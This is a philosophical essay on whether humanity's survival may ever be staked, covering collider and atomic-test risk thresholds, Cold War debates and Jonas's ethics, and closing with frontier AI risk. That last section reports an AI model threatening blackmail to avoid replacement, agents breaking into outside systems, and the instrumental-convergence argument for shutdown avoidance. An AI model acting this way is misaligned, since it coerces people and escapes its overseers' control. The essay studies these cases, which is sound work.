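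A de minimis threshold would let people disregard any risk with a probability below, say, one in a million. People who pursue every remote danger will neglect bigger ones. A threshold also protects them from Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection to worrying about AI and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those claims are anywhere near right, no sensible threshold would exclude the risk.

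Adopting a threshold means giving up the words "however improbable," and it would still let small risks add up. If each venture carries a one in a million risk of extinction, ten thousand ventures carry a combined risk of about 1%, and a million ventures carry about 63%. A promoter could also divide one dangerous project into many parts, each below the threshold. Governments could instead limit the total risk from all ventures in a century, but they would have to agree on who may take those risks. The threshold doesn't help the space agency either, because both of its risks are far too large to disregard.

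Another version of the rule forbids people to create new extinction risks but lets them leave old ones in place. People could obey it by abstaining, just as they can obey a ban on torture. But the agency would have to leave the asteroid alone and accept the higher risk. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is widely accepted in other cases. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save two others. But that patient would lose her life for the benefit of other people, whereas the mission halves the risk for everybody, so the usual reason for the distinction is missing. It can also be hard to say what counts as a new risk. A government that shuts down an asteroid defense after fifty years of successful use may be creating a danger or merely ceasing to remove one.

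Finally, we could read the rule as a duty to minimize extinction risk. People can always obey this, at least in principle, because some option is always at least as safe as the others. It also keeps much of what Jonas wanted, since no improvement could justify choosing a more dangerous option. The agency would run a 0.1% risk only because the alternative is riskier. But the duty is extremely demanding. A government could nearly always reduce the risk slightly by buying another telescope to look for asteroids, so it might never be allowed to build a hospital. Minimizing the risk also requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, which Jonas thought people often couldn't make.

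The most promising version combines this duty with a threshold. People must choose the option with the lower extinction risk unless the difference is too small to matter. This lets the agency launch its mission and the government build hospitals, but still forbids any appreciable increase in the risk for the sake of an improvement. However, it isn't Jonas's "never," and a lot depends on where the threshold is, a question physicists have had to face in practice.

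### Compton's three in a million

After Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date the meeting to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943. The earlier date is more likely, because Teller raised the problem in 1942 and his colleagues soon stopped worrying about it.

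Compton described the conversation in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956). "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he wrote, than to risk ending mankind. He and Oppenheimer agreed that the bombs must never be made unless calculations firmly showed that they could not explode the air or the sea. This is very close to Jonas's view that a leader may not risk humanity even to save his own nation.

The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. She writes that he would have stopped the project if the chances of vaporizing the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million," and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounts to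 roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the story. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word.

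The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, infers that Compton probably did give the number, because he apparently never corrected Buck's account, though he lived until 1962 and could easily have done so. But Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it, and the 1946 technical report contains no probability. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head." The figure has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original.

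So the number is evidence, at most, of what Compton, looking back, considered an acceptable risk, not of what anyone calculated before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. It also suggests that a person can sincerely say nothing justifies risking the end of humanity and still have a threshold in mind.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists who called ignition impossible had no experimental data on the relevant reactions, so nobody could rule it out completely at the time. In the 1946 report, the energy losses that would stop the fire were only about 1.6 times the gains from fusion at the least favorable temperatures, though these were far above what the bombs could produce. In the early 1950s, years after the test, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions. They found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed, which confirmed that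 Bethe was right.

Percy Bridgman, another Nobel laureate, was not satisfied with this kind of reasoning. Before the underwater tests of 1946, he told Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe seemed "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. The project had also lost its original justification as a rescue by the day of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, though the war with Japan continued.

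### How safe does a collider have to be?

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. The machine collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In theory, the collisions might produce a strangelet, a small clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it consumed the planet.

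Most physicists thought the theoretical case against this was convincing. Two teams also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays (fast particles from space) cause similar collisions. A report by outside physicists, commissioned by Brookhaven, argued that if such collisions produced dangerous strangelets above a certain rate, the strangelets would have destroyed the Moon during its 4.5 billion years. A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that strangelets would also have destroyed stars and that astronomers would have seen the explosions. The table gives both teams' upper bounds on the risk for ten years of operation, which Kent multiplied by a world population of six billion.

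| Source of the bound | Greatest risk compatible with the evidence | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favorable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The CERN team called its main bound "safe and stringent." Kent asked whether anyone would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. The first version of the report for Brookhaven described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." The revised report dropped that description after Kent criticized it, but as far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revision.

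The leader of the CERN team thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point, because a bound isn't an estimate, and the evidence was compatible with a risk of zero. Kent accepted this and deliberately left the theoretical arguments out of his assessment. But if scientists call a bound reassuring by itself, it is fair to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. Asking this is a moderate form of giving priority to the worse prognosis, in which evidence limits how bad the prognosis can be.

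Kent then worked out what threshold would be consistent with policy on other risks. British guidelines on radioactive waste called for a risk below one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. To keep expected deaths equally low, the risk of a catastrophe that killed all six billion people would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Kent also counted future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, about 10¹⁷ people will live in that period. Including them lowers the threshold to about 10⁻²² per year.

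Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test," under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't justify those deaths by saying that far more people die of natural causes. This is a good reply, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. It also applies to Jonas's rule, which is about what people choose to put at stake.

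These thresholds differ enormously, mainly because people disagree about how much future lives count and whether natural risks are the right comparison. More physics research won't settle either question. Kent therefore wanted the public to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

### If the safety argument is wrong

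Extremely low figures raise a further problem. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues then write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

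One chance in a thousand isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The CERN team's argument had about thirty steps, and if each had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Kent had made a similar point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Scientists normally ignore hypotheses that have at best a 1% chance of being right, but when trying to exclude a global catastrophe, even one chance in a million of error is alarmingly high.

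The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. The failure of past forecasts of extinction is weak evidence for the same reason. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the rate at which planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year.

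The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments against this danger in 2008. Black holes of this size should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous here while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if they lost their electric charge, and it would be hard to explain how they could. And if stable, neutral black holes did exist, either they would need more time to consume the Earth than the Earth has left, or cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument partly protects against a mistake in the others, which makes the case much stronger than one based on a single long calculation.

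Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a figure is a poor guide to the actual risk, because the argument behind it could be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

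Ord and colleagues did not think the safety report settled the question. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They saw no substantive argument for so low a figure.

A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make a disaster likely. The collider would still have to produce black holes, and these would have to fail to evaporate and grow fast enough to be dangerous. If each of these three conditions independently had one chance in ten, the combined probability would be 0.1%, just under the limit. But the chances may not be independent, since one mistake about gravity could affect all of them. With slightly different guesses, the risk would exceed the limit. Ord and colleagues recommend reducing this dependence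 on guesswork by having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger.

Even with these checks, no safety argument can bring the probability of disaster to zero, so a literal ban would have kept both colliders switched off. Such a ban would have been easy to obey, because leaving a collider off has no obvious dangers. Kent thought physicists could have met stricter limits without giving up their research, by doing more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments. He accepted that this would delay some experiments and prevent others, but thought it premature to worry about paralysis until someone showed that people couldn't apply such limits consistently.

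Kent also conceded that research might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives, and that the chance of this isn't necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The same is true of a discovery that would prevent extinction. At probabilities this low, nobody can say whether running the collider or leaving it off is more dangerous. The point at which people can't tell which option is safer seems a better basis for a threshold than the asteroid test, because a duty to choose the safer option gives no guidance there. But with a poorly understood technology, people may reach that point while the risks are still large, and those are the cases where Jonas most wanted them to hold back.

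## Does survival outrank freedom and progress?

A society that leaves a collider switched off gives up some knowledge of physics. During the Cold War, people thought they might have to give up much more to avoid extinction. If the Western countries had renounced nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own, nuclear war might have become less likely, but the Soviet government could have dictated terms to everyone else. According to a February 1958 Time report quoted in Christianity Today, Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected disarmament to bring Communist domination, but considered such domination "preferable to the prospect of nuclear war."

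### Risking extinction to stay free

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers published the opposite view in the same year, in a book translated as *The Future of Mankind*. According to Andren, Jaspers thought people would most likely exterminate themselves, and he hoped states would bind themselves by treaties and shared institutions. But he refused to submit to totalitarian rule for the sake of safety.

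According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers thought human life has worth because people can choose freely and can sacrifice themselves for something beyond survival. Following Hannah Arendt, he saw totalitarianism as the negation of this freedom. People under complete totalitarian rule would still be biologically alive, but he didn't count that as a truly human life. He therefore considered world domination as great a danger as the bomb, and held that "individual life as well as all life" may be staked for the sake of a life worth living.

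Jaspers had explained in 1945 why he thought such a regime might last, in a passage that Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces. Foreign armies had freed Germany from Hitler. If the English-speaking countries fell to dictatorship too, he said, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation." He granted that nobody can enslave people forever, but called this a very distant comfort.

The American philosopher Hook (1962), writing in Partisan Review, also thought that the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life. He argued that if fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies surrender, the people who died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that others now find tolerable. He also thought that people who surrendered would get no second chance to resist. The underground movements against Hitler had depended on free or hostile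 countries abroad. A Communist government with the only nuclear weapons, Hook argued, could threaten to destroy any town that sheltered resisters, and everyone who had favored surrender to survive would have the same reason to hand the resisters over.

But Hook also denied that people had to choose between war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror could hold until both sides agreed to disarm under controls, and that a West that gave in might end up "both Red and Dead," for example in a later war between rival Communist powers. If he was right, even someone who cared only about survival should have supported keeping the weapons. This part of his case concerns which policy is safer, like the comparison between deflecting an asteroid and leaving it alone. Jaspers makes the harder claim that risking humanity's existence would be justified even if surrender were safer.

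### Whose lives are they to sacrifice?

Günther Anders, who wrote the parable of Noah, found Jaspers's talk of sacrifice unconscionable. According to Bousquet, Anders objected that someone who volunteers millions of others for collective suicide is committing murder. *I'd Rather Be…* points out that the American bumper sticker "I'd rather be dead than red" expresses a personal choice, while another, "Better dead than red", makes the choice for a nation or for everybody.

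Jonas likewise allowed people to be reckless with their own lives but not with everything that others have. He acted on this distinction by risking his own life to resist a tyranny. According to Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, he vowed to return to Germany only as a soldier in a victorious army, and kept the vow. The distinction also answers, at least in part, Hook's question about the dead of that war. They could consistently risk their lives against Hitler and still deny that anyone may risk the whole species against his successors.

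Anders also argued that the bomb isn't a means to anything. People use a means to reach an end, and a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to have ends. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau came to a similar conclusion in 1961, after supporting American nuclear armament throughout the 1950s. He thought a person who dies for a cause wins a partial victory over death because other people survive to remember her and benefit from what she did. A nuclear war would kill those people too. Another contributor to the Partisan Review symposium that included Hook's essay wrote, "If we die, it will not be for freedom."

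These arguments work against anyone who would choose certain extinction over slavery. They are less effective against Jaspers and Hook, who defended risking extinction. If the West had kept its weapons and stayed both free and alive, the risk would have served a purpose and people would have been there to enjoy the result.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell objected to the risk itself in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He conceded that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would end the species. But he argued that extinction would be a "second death" on top of the deaths of everyone alive, because it would prevent all later generations from being born. The risk might be small, but he considered the stake infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity." He concluded that nobody has the right to gamble, since no one would get another chance after a loss.

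As with Pascal's wager, the appeal to infinity can't rank two policies that both carry some risk. Schell knew that people can't unlearn how to build nuclear weapons, so a disarmed world could rearm in a crisis. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries give up their weapons but stay ready to rebuild them, so that the threat of rearmament would deter cheating. He was looking for the safer policy, which is a better use of his argument than refusing all risk. But he then has to answer Hook with evidence about which policy is safer.

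### Does Jonas's theory let Jaspers back in?

Jonas seems to agree with Schell, since he allowed a statesman to stake a nation's existence but never humanity's. However, two parts of his theory support Jaspers's position. One is the exception for emergencies, since Jaspers wanted to avert an evil, not to improve anything. The other is the concern for humanity's essence. If a world dictatorship permanently destroyed people's capacity for responsibility, surrendering to it would stake that essence. In that case, Jonas's rule would forbid both armed resistance, because it risks extinction, and surrender, because it risks dehumanisation.

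Some made-up numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that a policy of keeping nuclear weapons has a 2% chance of ending in extinction and a 3% chance of ending in world dictatorship. Disarming has a 1% chance of ending in extinction and a 30% chance of ending in dictatorship. Let p be the probability that a world dictatorship would destroy responsibility for good, and count that outcome as equal to extinction, as Jaspers did. The chance of losing humanity in either sense is then

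2% + 3% × p if the West keeps its weapons, and

1% + 30% × p if it disarms.

These are equal when p is 1/27, or just under 4%. Keeping the weapons is safer for humanity if p is higher than that, and disarming is safer if p is lower. At these odds, Jaspers would be right if even one world dictatorship in ten were permanent and complete in this sense. Someone who thinks people always recover their freedom would disagree with him.

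History provides some evidence that societies can recover from totalitarian rule. People hid fugitives under Nazi occupation and circulated banned books under Soviet rule, so neither regime came close to eliminating responsibility. The Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, mostly without violence. But those countries had free neighbors, so their recovery doesn't test the case that worried Jaspers, in which totalitarian rule covers the whole world. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948 even with a free and prosperous country next door.

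For Jonas, the worst case would probably be a regime that used drugs or genetic design to make people incapable of objecting. Conquest by an ordinary dictatorship, by contrast, takes away freedoms that people can later regain. Nobody can regain anything after extinction, so there is good reason to accept a risk of conquest rather than an equal risk of extinction. But this doesn't show that survival always comes first, because permanently losing the capacity for responsibility would be a total loss in Jonas's own terms.

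### Bloch's hope and Jonas's modest aim

Unlike Jaspers, who wanted to protect a freedom that people already had, Ernst Bloch hoped for one that nobody had ever had. In *The Principle of Hope* (1954–1959), he described human beings and the world itself as unfinished. His formula for this was "S is not yet P," meaning that a thing has not yet become what it could be. He found hints of a better world in daydreams, fairy tales, religion and music, and expected socialism and technology to make it real. A few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium, he wrote, could make the Sahara disappear and turn Siberia and Greenland into a Riviera.

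Jonas thought the Earth couldn't support such plans. Even a limitless source of energy would produce waste heat, and the planet can absorb only so much. He also doubted a life of leisure would satisfy anyone. Fishing is a pleasant hobby for someone with other work to do, but hobbies would lose their spontaneity and their connection with any real need if they were all people had.

Jonas's deeper objection was to Bloch's words "not yet." He held that genuine human beings have always existed, with all their greatness and wretchedness, and that no generation is just a preparation for a later one. This matters for the rule on stakes because, if the people alive today are only a preparation for true humanity, a gamble that might lose them risks little. Jonas thought advocates of technological ventures lacked the premise that people have little to lose, and Bloch's philosophy can supply it.

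Bloch didn't draw this conclusion, and he distinguished educated hope from wishful thinking. Jonas's criticism shouldn't extend to every large hope. The abolition of slavery once looked utopian, and nobody had to stake humanity's existence to achieve it. Jonas accepted that people wouldn't act without some hope of achieving something, but he rejected hope that treats existing humanity as material.

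Jonas argued that keeping humanity going may demand large sacrifices, even though it can look like a timid aim compared with Bloch's utopia. He wanted rich societies to consume much less for the sake of poorer countries and later generations, though Dinneen notes that Jonas doubted privileged people would do this voluntarily. Jonas disliked the utopian side of Marxism but admired its "spirit of frugality" and its ability to make people enthusiastic about sacrifice, which he thought capitalism lacked.

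### Survival for whom?

Karl-Otto Apel, who used discourse ethics to defend the duty to preserve humanity, thought Jonas had left out half of responsibility. In *Diskurs und Verantwortung* (1988), he asked whether responsibility now meant only preservation and self-restraint, or still included liberation. He pointed out that the species could survive an ecological crisis if the rich let a large part of the world's poor starve. A principle that demands only survival can't explain why this would be wrong.

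In an example from Tiarsmith, five people live in a sealed biosphere, and one of them uses so much that its ecosystem will collapse. He could cut back, or the other four could use even less to compensate. They could also murder one of the five, leaving enough for the rest. All of these solutions keep people alive. On a larger scale, rich countries could protect the climate by preventing poor ones from industrialising. Apel's duty to move toward a community in which everyone affected has an equal say would rule out such unjust solutions.

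Jonas can partly answer Apel's objection, since he said that the older duties of justice and charity remain in force. Starving the poor is wrong because it violates those duties, whether or not it threatens the species. So Apel's example shows that the imperative is not a complete ethics, but Jonas had not claimed that it was.

Apel's stronger point is that people can't preserve humanity without also making progress. They want to preserve courts and parliaments too, which resulted from earlier struggles for emancipation. Survival may also require new institutions. Jaspers looked to treaties that would limit national sovereignty, and Morgenthau eventually favored world government. Both wanted to improve politics to avert a disaster, so Jonas's contrast between improving and rescuing doesn't hold here. But a duty to make progress doesn't permit people to stake humanity for it. They can campaign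 for a world court or for fairer trade without risking human extinction.

### "A well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny"

Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the sacrifices he thought necessary. According to Tiarsmith, Jonas saw advantages in autocracy because an autocrat can introduce unpopular measures without winning over a majority and can stick to a policy for decades. Elected leaders have to please people alive now, and future generations don't vote. Jonas believed that only an elite could take responsibility for the distant future "ethically and intellectually," and asked how a society could find such people and give them power.

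Jonas also considered whether leaders might have to lie to the public. In Plato's *Republic*, rulers tell citizens a "noble lie" about their origins so that they will accept their place in the city. Jonas called mass deception a dangerous game, but thought politics might eventually have nothing else to offer. In passages collected by Dinneen, he suggested that leaders might have to pursue a policy of fear "under the mask of the principle of hope," and wrote that if the truth is too hard to bear, "the good lie must do service." But he then wondered whether this underestimated people, and whether the grim truth could perhaps inspire the many as well as the few. He called that possibility "the better hope in dark times."

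These pages led to the charge of eco-authoritarianism, the view that only an authoritarian state can prevent ecological disaster. The historian Richard Wolin complained in *Heidegger's Children* (2001) that readers had neglected the political chapters, where Jonas considers a benign tyranny to curb destructive habits. Kerry Whiteside argued in *Precautionary Politics* (2006) that authoritarianism follows from Jonas's premises that most people can't follow the science and won't limit themselves voluntarily. Whiteside added that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealised communism.

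Dinneen replies that Jonas does discuss the failings of actual communist states. Dinneen's main defence is that Jonas's talk of tyranny and lies is an exercise in the heuristics of fear. Jonas shows readers the kind of government that an ecological emergency would force on them, which gives them a reason to change their habits while they are still free to choose. Dinneen quotes Jonas's remark that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary."

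This reading explains why Jonas dwells on such an unpleasant prospect, but "compelled if necessary" is more than a warning. Jonas thought governments should use compulsion if persuasion failed, and he presented the powers of an autocrat as real advantages. Dinneen also suggests that Jonas may have concealed some of his views from careless readers. That makes the defence hard to test, because readers can explain away almost any passage by appealing to a hidden intention. Dinneen himself asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny.

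Jonas was probably wrong about autocracy. Tiarsmith points out that an autocrat also belongs to the present generation and can benefit from neglecting the future, and nobody can vote him out if he does. He also needs public cooperation, because the damage comes from what millions of people do every day, and they may revolt against austerity. Citizens don't have to understand the science themselves. Once they accept that humanity must continue, they can rely on experts, just as people floss because dentists tell them to. Tiarsmith recommends that democracies protect future generations in their constitutions, as several countries already do, so that judges can check laws against that protection.

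Deception would also undermine Jonas's method. His rule on forecasts applies to well-founded warnings, and people can't tell which warnings are well founded if the government lies about them. The Soviet authorities concealed the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals for about thirty years, which kept the public and most scientists from learning from it. Coronel Tarancón offers a better solution when voters won't tolerate the measures that nature requires. An accurate scientific picture of the catastrophe can make restrictions look like the lesser evil, so people may accept them without being deceived.

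Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, calls the noble lie self-contradictory because it coerces people into a responsibility they should take on freely. Jonas is especially vulnerable to this criticism because he made responsibility the essence of humanity. Jaspers would rather risk extinction than accept tyranny, but Jonas was prepared to consider tyranny as a way for humanity to survive. Both judgments depend on how long the tyranny would last. Jonas can defend his position only if people could later remove their rulers and recover the habit of governing themselves.

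### May people be inhumane to keep humanity alive?

Jonas asked whether people may be inhumane so that human beings can continue to live on the Earth, but he didn't really answer. Tiarsmith says they may, but only if no other course of action would preserve the conditions of ethics. In that case, his version of the imperative requires the action, even if it would otherwise be a crime. He adds that past atrocities haven't made ethical conduct impossible, so a new one wouldn't necessarily destroy the conditions it was meant to preserve.

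A crime committed to protect humanity's survival is still wrong if a decent alternative exists. Tiarsmith imagines a country whose use of technology threatens everyone. Other countries could try diplomacy, sanctions or military force, and he thinks any of these might be legitimate. They could also slaughter the entire population, which would end the threat just as surely. The imperative alone doesn't rule this out, because humanity would survive, so Tiarsmith relies on the rest of morality to do so. Satisfying the imperative is necessary for an action to be acceptable, but not sufficient.

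In practice, nobody can be certain that all the decent options have run out, since a new invention might still help. A would-be tyrant can exploit this uncertainty by arguing that oppression may be the only way to save humanity and that, by Jonas's own rule, people must plan for the worse forecast. Tiarsmith admits that this is worrying, and mainly advises people to act early enough to avoid such a situation.

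A stronger reply is that the rule on forecasts also applies to the tyrant's plan. Rulers who take emergency powers often keep them, and a permanent dictatorship with modern technology could threaten the essence of humanity. That forecast is at least as well grounded as most predictions of extinction. So anyone who proposes inhumane means can't keep the plan secret, and has to show publicly that nothing else would work and that those means are less likely to ruin humanity than the danger they are meant to prevent.

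### A limit or a goal

Much of the conflict between survival and other values depends on whether the imperative is a limit on what people may do or a goal they must pursue. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished these two ways of caring about rights. As a limit, the right to life forbids a sheriff from hanging an innocent man, even to prevent a riot in which several people would die. But if the sheriff's goal is to minimize killings, he should hang the man.

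The goal of preventing extinction has monstrous consequences if nothing limits it. If a government counts Kent's 10¹⁷ future people equally with those alive now, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives (10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁸). The government could then justify killing fifty million people for a reduction in risk too small for anyone to measure.

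Jonas worded his rule as a limit on action, under which humanity must never become a stake, and it leaves most of freedom and progress unrestricted. People can overthrow a dictator, redistribute land or cure a disease without endangering the species, so the rule does not forbid these actions. It takes priority over freedom and progress only in the few ventures that would put humanity at risk.

But the asteroid case showed that a bare limit isn't enough. People also need a duty to reduce existing dangers, and that duty is a goal. The best way to combine the limit and the goal is to let people pursue the goal only by means that the rest of morality permits. A government could then pay for telescopes, ban dangerous experiments and negotiate disarmament, but it couldn't murder or enslave people to improve humanity's odds of survival.

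This still leaves Tiarsmith's desperate case, in which only an atrocity would save humanity. If all duties depend on humanity's existence, as he and Jonas believe, it is hard to see how a duty to one victim could outweigh saving humanity. But a person can accept in principle that the atrocity would be permissible in such a case and still deny that any government may commit one based on its own forecast.

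## Is building frontier AI a wager of the forbidden kind?

Most warnings that frontier AI could cause extinction concern future systems that would outperform people at nearly everything, usually called superintelligence. A company trying to build superintelligence may be gambling with humanity, while a programmer improving translation software isn't obviously doing so. Jonas's argument raises several questions about such a company. Is humanity's existence or essence at stake, and is the danger more than a fantasy? Could people undo the step? Is the aim to improve life or to rescue something, and have the people at risk agreed?

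### What developers say is at stake

Several AI developers have themselves warned of the technology's dangers. Torres quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them.

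Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Toby Ord, who worked on flawed safety arguments, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. Both estimates include outcomes in which humanity survives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more guarded. It notes that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of "loss of control," in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the report, the systems available when it came out in February 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in some of the relevant ones.

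So if the danger is real, developers can't claim they staked humanity's existence unknowingly. But a chief executive's alarm doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

### Is the danger seriously grounded?

Jonas's rule on forecasts applies only to dangers with a mechanism that people can check, as Teller's worry about the atmosphere had. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a mechanism for the danger from AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

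Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing its goals directly, so the system may pursue something other than what they wanted. Most goals are easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and harder if it is switched off. A system with almost any goal would therefore have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If the system were also far more capable than people, it could take what they need to live.

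The Brazilian philosopher Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, gives the example of a machine built to make toothpicks that destroys every tree on Earth. The machine does not need to hate trees or people to do this. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the term "cognitive indifference" to describe how a superintelligence could optimize the planet's resources without regard for whether humanity exists. Henriques points out that the machine does not need to be conscious either, since simulated intelligence would do the same damage.

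*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment led by Anthropic researchers, tested parts of this mechanism by giving 16 AI models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 produced a threat to expose him in 96% of trials. The researchers had not told it to blackmail anyone, but they had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

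In 2026 developers also disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authority, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents happened outside staged experiments, and they show that developers can't yet reliably keep their systems within the limits they set. They don't show that any system aimed to kill people or had the means to kill everyone. People were still able to find out what had happened and intervene.

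Critics concentrate on the last steps of the argument, from a disobedient system to one that nobody can stop and then to extinction, which remain untested. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Almost none considered the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that such a system would depend on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence would run into resource constraints and the laws of physics, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

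These are fair criticisms of the papers, but we learn less from them about the danger. A system wouldn't have to be conscious or improve itself without limit to escape control. Being much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be enough. The review also covered only papers found in a September 2024 search, so it missed the blackmail experiment and the 2026 incidents.

Torres, who is also sceptical, argues that each detail added to a scenario like *AI 2027*, a detailed account that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. This is a good reason not to plan around one particular story, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. The more ways there are for people to lose control, the more likely it is that they will lose it in some way.

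Estimates of the risk from AI are unreliable. Henriques cites a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 10% that human failure to control future AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other respondents to the same survey, asked about such an outcome from AI for any reason, gave a median of 5%. The broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one, so the answers depended at least partly on who was asked or how.

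Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from above 95% (Yudkowsky) to about 0.05%, which one of the reviewed papers thought developers could reach by building agents out of language models. Bareis and colleagues suspect that such figures mainly lend authority to the people who quote them. Even a 0.05% risk is high by the standards that physicists have applied to themselves. It is more than 150 times the three-in-a-million risk at which Arthur Compton would supposedly have stopped the atomic bomb project. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.05% risk would amount to about four million expected deaths among people now alive.

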